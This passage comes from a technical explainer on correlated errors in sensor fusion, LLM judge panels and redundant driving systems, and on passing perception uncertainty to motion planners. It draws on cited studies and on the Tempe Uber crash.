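Covariance intersection is more useful when the sources are accurate about different things. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 along the pavement and 16 across it, and the other has the reverse. Equal weights give a variance of 1.9 in both directions, far better than 16, though independent errors would justify 0.94. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a better bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not always the best choice.

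*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines a safe bound as one that holds for every covariance in a set of possible ones. Engineers who know something about the correlation can rule out some of these covariances, which can tighten the bound. Suppose two sensors each have an error variance of 4 m², of which 3 comes from a map that both may use and 1 from independent sensor noise. Averaging their estimates might not reduce the map error, but it halves the noise variance, so the robot can safely report a variance of 3.5 m².

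### Double counting

Shared errors can also arise when the same evidence arrives twice. Suppose robot A sends its position estimate to robot B, which has no information of its own and sends the estimate back. If A treats the reply as independent evidence, its reported variance falls from 4 to 2. If the robots repeat the exchange, the variance halves each time and reaches about 0.004 after ten rounds, although neither robot has taken a new measurement. Covariance intersection would keep the variance at 4.

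In a large network, a robot's estimate may pass through many other robots before returning to it, and each adds some real evidence, so the returning estimate combines old and new evidence. Robots can attach a record of origin to each piece of evidence and ignore repeats, but the records grow with the network. Covariance intersection needs no records, but it also discards some of the new evidence.

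LLM agents can count the same evidence more than once when they read each other's work. Suppose one agent guesses which of two accounts belongs to a customer and writes the guess in the customer's notes. A second agent reads the notes and repeats the guess in a report, and a third cites the report. A supervising agent that finds all three documents may treat their agreement as independent evidence, although it comes from a single guess.

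If the two accounts were equally likely at first, and the original guess is four times as likely to name the right account as the wrong one, the supervisor should be 80% confident. Treating the three documents as independent multiplies the odds by 4 three times, giving 64 to 1, or 98% confidence. The documents may word the guess differently, so a search for duplicates wouldn't catch the repetition. The supervisor needs to know which observations each document relied on.

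Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest that biases shared by several models could compound when the models' outputs return as inputs through messages or code. This remains a hypothesis in their paper because their experiments had models answer questions separately.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have long dealt with backups that fail together. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several redundant parts, such as a flood that reaches both of a plant's emergency generators. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable every redundant part at once. If each of two parts fails with probability Q, both fail with probability of about

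βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers common causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

Suppose the robot's camera and lidar each miss 1 person in 1,000, and the robot slows down if either detects someone. The table gives the number of people per million whom every sensor misses, including a case with a third sensor of the same quality.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two sensors | Three sensors |
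| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, the pair misses about 100 times as many people as two independent sensors would. A third sensor barely helps, because the common causes make it miss too. The money for a third sensor might do more good if it were spent on removing a common cause, for example by mounting the first two sensors where the same splash of mud can't cover both.

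When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in ordinary statistics, then removes nearly all of the expected benefit of redundancy. β values of 1% to 10% are common in assessments of industrial hardware. They are usually based on checklists and past incidents, since a plant rarely has enough double failures to measure β directly.

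The model crudely assumes that a common cause disables every part. Heavy rain may disable the camera but only somewhat raise the lidar's chance of a miss. The formula would also be hard to apply to software, because when one copy of a program fails, an identical copy given the same input always fails too.

### Validating two driving systems separately

Redundancy matters to makers of self-driving cars because serious errors must be so rare that road tests can hardly measure them. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. In 2017 its researchers argued that directly confirming a serious-error rate of one in a billion would take about a billion examples, but that testing each system separately on about 100,000 examples would be enough if the systems' errors were approximately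 independent.

The argument still holds if the errors are not fully independent, as long as the probability of a joint error exceeds the product of the separate probabilities by no more than a modest constant factor. Mobileye's researchers defended this assumption by pointing to physical differences between the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to harmless metal objects, whereas cameras handle metal objects well but struggle in bad weather. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expected cameras to miss real objects and lidar to detect objects that aren't there.

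Mixed driving conditions can make the factor large. Suppose visibility is bad in 1% of driving hours, and each system has a serious miss in 1% of those hours and none in good visibility. Tested separately, each system has a miss once in 10,000 hours, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both will miss in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But even if their misses are independent in bad visibility, both miss in the same hour once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often.

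Testing sources separately can't reveal whether their errors are dependent. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, points out that measuring dependence requires paired errors from the same moments. In one of Graf's examples, two sensors have their largest errors in perpendicular directions, yet parts of their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

Paired tests also require a very large amount of data. If an event never happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. To confirm that the radar and lidar system misses no more than 1 in 10,000 of the objects that the cameras miss, it would have to catch all of about 30,000 such objects. If the cameras miss one every 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 300 million hours. Confirming directly that joint failures occur no more than once in 100 million hours would take just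 as long. The reduction in testing time therefore comes entirely from assuming independence.

A smaller paired test is still worth doing. A million hours of driving would produce about 100 camera misses. If the other system caught them all, we could be fairly confident that it shares less than 3% of the camera's misses, and so that both fail together at most about once in 330,000 hours. Engineers can also replay recorded drives, concentrate on fog and low sun, or simulate difficult scenes, though simulations include only the common causes of failure that their designers thought of.

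The two systems may also share parts other than their sensors, so a wrong map, a faulty clock or a planner that misuses a correct detection can make both fail. The people who labeled their training data may have made the same omissions for both, such as never marking a person who is lying down.

Redundancy against missed objects also increases false alarms. If the car brakes when either system detects an obstacle, independent miss rates multiply but false alarm rates roughly add. Braking only when both agree reverses this. Using different physical principles, as Mobileye proposes, is a sound way to lower β. But using separate validation to establish a rate of at most one failure per 100 million hours relies on a number that nobody has measured.

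### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often ask several LLMs the same question and take the majority answer, or have a panel of them judge another model's work. To see how shared errors limit such panels, suppose each of n votes has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

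σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of m independent votes would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of voters is equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine LLMs from seven developers. In the main test, the LLMs judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Any answer that differed from the most common human answer counted as an error. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one on average.

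Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task that involves choosing the more likely explanation of events, and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
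| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, main test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The majority vote beat the best model only once, and by a margin too small to be meaningful. But it did much better than the average model on the panel, whose accuracy was about 67.5% in Kohli's main test and 74.6% in the legal test. Finding the best model requires questions with known answers. A developer who has a few hundred of them should probably pick the best model, while one who has none may still gain from a vote.

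The legal panel lost to its best member partly because each member had one vote. Their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so weak models could outvote strong ones. Shared errors also contributed, because when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these shared mistakes came from the questions. Several of the hardest ones concerned a document that the models had not received, and one had a faulty answer option.

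Manrique and colleagues also report that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they conclude that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when judges share errors. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed.

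Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, because a third of the items came from the ones people disagreed on most. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the main panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.94.

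The effective number of votes measures the variance of an average, so it doesn't determine how often a majority will be right. The 1/ρ limit isn't fixed for all LLM panels either, since adding a judge with unusual errors would lower the average correlation. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective number of votes from nine judges to about 3.5.

### Why the errors don't average out

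In a simple common-cause model, suppose 10% of questions mislead every judge, and on the rest each judge errs independently with probability 1/9. Each judge is then wrong 20% of the time. If the wrong judges always give the same answer, a panel of three is wrong 13% of the time. Adding more judges brings the error rate closer to 10% but not below it, because no voting rule can recover the right answer when every judge is misled.

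Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive such a floor for a smoother model. Each LLM has a hidden score on each true-or-false question, made up of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The model errs if its score falls below a threshold. If every model errs with probability ε, and every pair of hidden scores has correlation r, the best possible way of combining infinitely many models still errs with probability

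Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.55, the floor is 13%. The value 0.55 was the average for 12 LLMs on medical exam questions, although hidden scores correlate more strongly than the errors themselves, so it isn't comparable to Kohli's 0.391.

More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes have helped little. Kohli compared the real panel with a simulated one in which each judge kept its own error pattern but erred independently of the others. In the main test, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error patterns from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the two panels on any of the four tests.

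Discussion between judges can even reduce accuracy. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small models could judge whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. Juries of three gained only 0.06 percentage points. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts and then revised their own, accuracy fell in every set-up tested. One possible reason is that debate lets a persuasive error spread to judges who would otherwise have voted against it.

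### Choosing a more diverse panel

If errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When models share errors, a weaker model can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others' mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues build a panel by adding one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers give the most new information about the right answer. Their method requires a set of questions with known answers.

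On the medical questions, panels of five chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. That panel did no better than its best member, GPT-5-chat, which was wrong about 16.9% of the time in one run, and most of the improvement came from avoiding this outcome. A method that put more emphasis on avoiding similar answers did worse because it picked several weak models.

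Tieman and Markou choose panels without labelled questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compress together, since texts with similar structure take less space when stored jointly. They then removed the similarity that remained after shuffling the characters, which reflects the text's length and letters rather than their order.

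They used the remaining score to pick diverse panels of five models and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally capable models. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and on the remaining questions no answer had a majority. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels gave no fewer wrong answers than the other panels did when answering the same number of questions.

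Choosing models from different developers is a poor substitute for measuring their errors. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors were all from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes, probably because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

### Bounding shared error without labels

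Measuring error correlation normally requires knowing the right answers, which an agent at work rarely does. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a method, the consistency floor, that can prove some shared errors exist without that knowledge. It gives two models a claim and its opposite. Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same falsehood.

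Suppose two models check 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these pairs, both also accept the true claim. The floor is 6%, and anyone can calculate it without knowing which claims are true. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim, so that model's answers are consistent but wrong. Without labels, no one can tell such pairs from those the models got right.

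Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted were false, and the proven floor was between 2% and 11%. These figures correct for some models' tendency to answer "yes" to everything, which would otherwise make contradictions more common and the floor look more effective.

A low floor is not evidence that shared errors are rare, because training models to answer opposite claims consistently removes the contradictions but may leave the errors. The guarantee also fails if both claims in a pair can be true or both can be false. For the office agent, "this record belongs to the sender" and "this record belongs to someone else" are a suitable pair, but "the sender moved in March" and "the sender moved in April" are not.

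The same study helps explain why diversity achieves so little. The probability that two models both accept a false claim follows the formula given earlier for two successive steps, with error rates in place of success rates. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the original correlation and lowering each error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

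The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. The researchers also judged claims with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but mixed pairs still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse, both accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of a second model used as a checker therefore deserves at least as much attention as its family.

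### Attacks on several sources at once

These estimates all describe ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose unusual ones. Suppose the robot's camera and lidar both miss one person in a million during normal use. An attacker who finds an object that hides whatever is behind it from both sensors can use it repeatedly, and both sensors may then fail nearly every time. The test data contain no such object, so neither the measured correlation nor β reflects the danger.

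Panels of LLM judges have the same weakness. A passage written to mislead one judge may also mislead others trained on similar text, even if their mistakes on ordinary inputs have little in common.

A second source can still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to defeat both with one input. How much harder depends on the best possible attack. Random sampling is unlikely to find that attack, so testers have to try to defeat the combined system, including whatever it does when its sources disagree. A delivery robot that stops whenever its sensors disagree is safer against an attack on one sensor, but the same attack can keep it from making any deliveries.

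## Passing uncertainty from perception to planning

The modules of a driving system mostly work in series, unlike two sensors that look for the same person and can be checked against each other. A detector finds objects in the sensor data, a tracker links successive detections into tracks, a predictor forecasts where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's own path. If an earlier module leaves uncertainty out of its output, the planner can't take it into account.

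### What each handover leaves out

Suppose a person stands at the kerb at dusk, 40 m ahead of a self-driving car. Information about them is handed over three times before the car reacts.

| Handover | A full estimate would contain | Usual output | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector to tracker | The probability that the object exists, a probability for each class, and its position and size with a covariance | One box with one label, if confidence exceeds a threshold | Faint objects and second-choice labels |
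| Tracker to predictor | Position and velocity with a covariance, and the probability of each way to link detections into tracks | One track per object | Measurement error and possible mix-ups between people |
| Predictor to planner | Every plausible path, with its probability and spread | One path or a few | Unlikely but dangerous moves |

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this loss to all-or-nothing choices, such as dropping every detection below a threshold or assigning each detection to exactly one track. It adds that most predictors don't use the probability that an object exists. If the detector is 40% confident that a person is there for five frames in a row and the threshold is 50%, the predictor receives nothing. Yet five weak detections in the same place can be much stronger evidence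 than one, unless they all come from the same error, such as mistaking a shadow for a person.

A missing covariance makes forecasts too narrow. Suppose the tracker's estimates of the person's position and velocity have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.3 m/s. Three seconds ahead, these errors alone give a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.95 m. If the person's unpredictability adds another 0.5 m, the total is 1.07 m. A predictor that treats the track as exact gives only 0.5 m.

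A predictor trained on real tracker output could learn the typical size of these errors, but it would still be overconfident when the tracker is unusually uncertain, for example in heavy rain. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks assume perfect tracks, so many predictors don't learn even the typical size.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the system's labels and predictions second by second.

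The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was generally to follow that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
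| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

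The woman was walking across the road, but the system never predicted that she would cross. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. Avoiding her would then have taken harder braking than the system's limits allowed. The software delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms, then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

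An earlier prediction would have left enough room to stop. The system's braking could increase by 5 m/s² each second to a maximum of 7 m/s², so the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. It was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact.

An object's past positions don't depend on what it is, so a tracker such as a Kalman filter could have kept a single history of her movement while separate probabilities recorded the doubt about her label. Passing on those probabilities without the history might not have helped. A forecast weighted 40% vehicle, 40% bicycle and 20% other would have mixed following the lane with standing still, because the system gave no label the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system could predict such a crossing only from the observed velocity of an object that it continually labelled a pedestrian.

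Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to treat crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because the new version also labelled her correctly and, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, included further changes.

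The lost history explains the software's poor predictions but was only one part of the failure. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Ways to pass on more

The simplest remedy is to add class probabilities and covariances to the messages that modules already exchange. This needs little extra computation, and engineers can read the numbers. But a covariance describes a single cloud of possible positions, so it poorly represents doubt about which of two people a track belongs to. The next module must also learn to use the extra numbers.

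Another option is to sample whole scenes. The shape at the kerb might be a person in one sample and a postbox in the next, and the predictor and planner process each sample in turn. Samples can represent almost any kind of uncertainty, including errors that affect several objects together. However, this method can take a lot of computation, since 100 samples need about 100 forecasts. It can also miss rare dangers. A possibility with a 1% chance is absent from all 100 samples 37% of the time.

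A neural detector can instead pass on its learned features, the internal numbers from which it computes boxes and labels. These may preserve traces of a faint shape or a second-choice label that a box would leave out. But Wang and colleagues note that learned features are harder to interpret, often need more training data and computation, and may require engineers to retrain the whole system when they replace one module.

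Joint end-to-end training adjusts all the modules together to improve the final plan. It usually relies on learned features, because thresholds and hard assignments block the training signal that earlier modules need to improve. It can teach the detector to preserve whatever matters for driving, but the modules' goals can conflict, and a good overall score can hide one module's poor performance.

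### Training a predictor to use a covariance

Adding a covariance to a predictor's inputs may not change its forecasts. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* with Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts several possible paths, each with its own spread. They report that the extra input alone left the forecasts' uncertainty unchanged.

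They blame the training, which rewards a forecast for giving high probability density to the position the object actually reached. For any one recorded position, the best possible forecast is an infinitely narrow spike there.

This explanation is incomplete. If a forecaster states variance v and its mean squared error is m, its average loss over many cases is, apart from a constant,

½ ln v + m/(2v)

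which is lowest when v = m. Given enough realistic examples, the training therefore rewards an honest variance. It can still fail if the network memorises its examples, or if the covariances it receives have little to do with the actual errors. The second problem may apply here, because the real datasets had no covariances and the researchers generated them with Kalman filters.

Their remedy adds a training penalty based on the distance between the forecast and a normal distribution centred on the true future position, with the tracker's covariance. The penalty discourages forecasts much narrower than the tracker's uncertainty, but it also makes the predictor depend on the tracker's calibration. The covariance describes how precisely the tracker can locate a person, not how predictable the person is. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) makes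 a similar distinction and concentrates on uncertainty about future motion.

Ivanovic and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated particles that influence each other's motion. They counted how many true positions fell inside regions that should contain a known share of them. For the original Trajectron++, the share inside was 4 percentage points too high at 0.2 seconds ahead, which is slightly cautious, and 17 points too low at 0.8 seconds, which is clearly overconfident. Yet its log loss was slightly lower, and so slightly better, than the new method's, at −5.70 against −5.53 for 0.2 seconds and −4.68 against −4.12 for 0.6 seconds. The researchers also report better-calibrated forecasts on recordings of real pedestrians and vehicles.

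### Why better calibration may not improve the drive

Suppose a predictor reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m when the true figure is 1 m. Its engineers have found by trial and error that the car drives well if the planner keeps four reported standard deviations, or 2 m, from other road users. If someone then corrects the predictor, the planner keeps 4 m away, and the car can no longer pass a cyclist on a narrow street. The improved calibration makes the car drive worse until someone retunes the planner.

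A calibrated predictor may still be poor at distinguishing pedestrians who will step into the road from those who won't. If it gives everyone at the kerb the same 2% chance of stepping out, the planner has no basis for slowing down for one person rather than another.

In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers should judge a module's uncertainty by how the rest of the system uses it. One of their two test systems warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. In that system, a detector gives each sighting a confidence score, and a tracker turns the scores into a probability that the vehicle exists.

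The simplest tracker used each score unadjusted, while two others used the mean and variance of recent scores. As the detector's calibration got worse, the simplest tracker's risk of a large error rose most steeply. A better tracker can therefore make up for some of the detector's miscalibration. Of the three trackers, the one that missed the fewest objects had a miss rate of 0.204, compared with 0.217 for a tracker that ignored the scores, but its false-alarm rate was higher, at 0.079 compared with 0.048.

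The second system was a driving stack built around Trajectron++. The researchers took two measures of uncertainty from its forecasts, the spread of the most likely path and the uncertainty about which path the other road user would take. They paired each measure with two planners. When uncertainty was high, one planner gave other road users more room, and the other relied less on the forecast and kept to the middle of its lane. The costs below are multiplied by 100 and are relative to a system that knew the other road user's future path, so a negative number means a lower cost than that system's.

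| Response to uncertainty | Measure of uncertainty | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Give more room | Spread of likeliest path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Give more room | Doubt about which path | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Keep to the lane | Spread of likeliest path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Keep to the lane | Doubt about which path | −0.19 | 8.28 |

The planner that gave more room drove better overall than the baseline with one measure and worse with the other, although both measures came from the same forecasts. Keeping to the lane improved overall driving but left the car closer to other road users, and the safety cost measures that closeness. These tests scored each plan on its own, so they can't show how one decision affects the next.

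### A comparison in simulated traffic

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested a planner in simulations where the effects of its decisions could build up. They used nuPlan, a driving benchmark based on real recordings, with simulated vehicles that react to the car. They gave the planner forecasts from Trajectron++, from HAICU (a version of Trajectron++ that also takes class probabilities as input), or from a method that assumed every vehicle would keep its current velocity, with a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 m.

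| Forecasts | Driving score, 3 s ahead | Driving score, 8 s ahead | Position error, 8 s | Log loss, 8 s | Calibration error (ECE), 8 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 4.7 m | 3.29 | 0.13 |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 5.7 m | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3.9 m | 1,720 | 0.14 |

When the planner planned eight seconds ahead, the car drove much better with HAICU's forecasts than with Trajectron++'s, even though HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate. Shah and colleagues attribute this to HAICU's better-calibrated uncertainty and conclude that the quality of the whole forecast distribution matters more than positional accuracy.

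The results support that only in part. NuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities, so HAICU couldn't use the information it was designed to pass on. The two networks had the same expected calibration error, although HAICU's forecasts were narrower and had a lower log loss. Log loss doesn't explain the driving scores well either. The constant-velocity forecasts had by far the worst log loss, yet the car drove better with them than with Trajectron++, and the difference from HAICU was small enough to be due to chance. They may have worked because the planner replans continually, so errors far into the forecast matter less.

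On a separate dataset that does include class probabilities, HAICU's position error when predicting three seconds ahead was 0.63 m, compared with 0.72 m for Trajectron++. This result is better evidence that passing on class probabilities helps prediction, but the researchers didn't run the planner on that dataset.

They also tested how miscalibrated forecasts affect the planner by multiplying every predicted covariance by a factor between 1/4 and 5. With HAICU, the driving score was 0.77 at a factor of 1/3, 0.73 without scaling and 0.64 at a factor of 5. With Trajectron++, the scores at the same factors were 0.58, 0.56 and 0.47. Most of these scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06, so the small gain from shrinking the covariances may be noise, but greatly enlarging them clearly made the car drive worse with HAICU.

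Shrinking HAICU's covariances to a quarter of their original size raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of an expert driver's, but cut the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Which covariance gets the best overall driving score therefore depends partly on how the benchmark weighs progress against safety, and that covariance may not be the best calibrated.

### Planners that freeze

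Well-calibrated forecasts can be too wide for a planner to find any acceptable path. Suppose a car and an oncoming vehicle are each in the middle of their lanes, with their centres 3.5 m apart sideways, and would touch if that distance fell to 2 m. A planner that accepts at most a 1% risk of collision might require a distance of at least 2 m plus 2.33 times the standard deviation of the forecast for the other vehicle's sideways position. If that standard deviation is above 0.64 m, staying in lane breaks the rule, although drivers routinely pass each other at this distance.

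The forecast is so wide partly because it describes only what the car knows now. By the time the vehicles meet, the car will have seen much more. A planner that ignores this later information needs one path that is safe in every case. Shah and colleagues' planner reduces the problem by fixing only the first action and preparing different later actions for each manoeuvre the other vehicles might make.

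In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) report what happens when a planner runs out of acceptable paths. They simulated a car meeting one other vehicle at a four-way junction without traffic lights. Their system estimates the probability that the other vehicle will go straight, turn left or turn right, forecasts a path and its covariance for each case, and adds the uncertainty about the car's own position. If the most likely path has a collision risk above 1%, the system marks off a safe part of the car's lane and plans only within it. The planner always has a solution because the car can always stop short.

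The researchers compared it with two other planners. The first received the same forecasts but applied the risk limit while searching for a path. The second ignored uncertainty and assumed that the other vehicle would continue in a straight line.

| Planner, 100 trials each | Collided | Crossed safely | Got stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues' system | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Risk limit inside the search | 10 | 58 | 32 |
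| No uncertainty | 36 | 64 | 0 |

The planner with the risk limit inside its search found no solution in 14% of its planning cycles. It then repeated its last workable command, which sometimes caused a collision. A planner that can fail to find a solution therefore needs a safe fallback. The new system's caution slowed the car. When the other vehicle went straight, crossing took 13.1 seconds, compared with 7.7 seconds for the planner that ignored uncertainty.

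The 36 collisions are weak evidence for passing uncertainty to the planner, because 35 of them occurred when the other vehicle turned left and the planner had assumed it would go straight. A better single prediction might have prevented many of them.

Xu and colleagues also disabled parts of their system. Collisions rose to 29% when it received a random guess about the other vehicle's intention, to 9% when it used straight-line forecasts, and to 5% when it underestimated errors in the measured positions. The random guess was presented as certain but was wrong two-thirds of the time, so the first test mainly shows the harm of a confident mistake. The last test comes closest to removing a covariance, but if the trials were independent, a gap as large as 5 to 0 would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

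The system also loses information at its final handover, because it acts only on the other vehicle's most likely intention. Suppose that vehicle has a 50% chance of turning right, which is harmless, and a 45% chance of turning left, which would cause a collision 90% of the time. The true risk is at least 40%, but considering only the most likely intention gives a risk near zero. The researchers reply that the covariance grows when intentions are about equally likely, which makes the car more cautious. But in their formula, this growth depends on how much the three cases differ in their estimates of the vehicle's current position and motion, and those estimates may be nearly the same before a turn begins.

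### Modular or end-to-end?

End-to-end systems range from DAVE-2, an early network that turned camera images directly into control commands, to UniAD, which still produces detections and forecasts before planning. Their main appeal is that designers don't have to decide in advance what each module should pass on. If a pedestrian's glance towards the road helps to predict a crossing, training can preserve that cue even though a bounding box and its covariance don't represent it. These systems also need fewer human labels for intermediate results, so they are easier to train on more data.

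The Tempe crash illustrates the appeal of joint training. Engineers had written the rule that discarded an object's history, and a jointly trained network could have learned that the history was useful. But it would have needed enough examples of people crossing away from crosswalks, and a network can also learn bad rules that nobody wrote down.

Critics such as Ivanovic and colleagues reply that end-to-end systems make it hard to trace how perceptual uncertainty affects later decisions, or to work out what would have happened if that uncertainty had been different. Xu and colleagues add that engineers cannot inspect the safety margins of these systems or formally guarantee them.

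Investigators could explain the Tempe software's behaviour because it had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. With a network that maps images directly to steering, they could replay the drive with altered images and see how the steering changed, but they would have no recorded prediction to check. Intermediate outputs like UniAD's help explain a plan as long as the plan depends on them. If the planner works from learned features instead, the displayed forecast may look correct without showing what the plan was based on.

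A system can have readable outputs and still be unsafe, as Uber's software showed. Many modular systems also contain neural networks that are hard to interpret. The practical advantage of modular systems is that engineers can change one quantity passed between modules and watch how the car responds, as Shah and colleagues did with the covariances. An end-to-end network may have no single number that corresponds to a covariance, so its developers have to rely more on testing how the whole system drives. The experiments described here compared modular designs only with each other, so they don't establish whether modular or end-to-end systems drive more safely.

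## Setting limits on risk over a whole path

A limit on risk can apply to one moment or to a whole trip. Suppose the delivery robot's probability of slipping off the kerb must be at most 5% over a path of 20 steps. The simplest way to guarantee this is to allow at most 0.25% at each step. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Unlike multiplying success probabilities, the rule doesn't require independence.

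### What the union bound wastes

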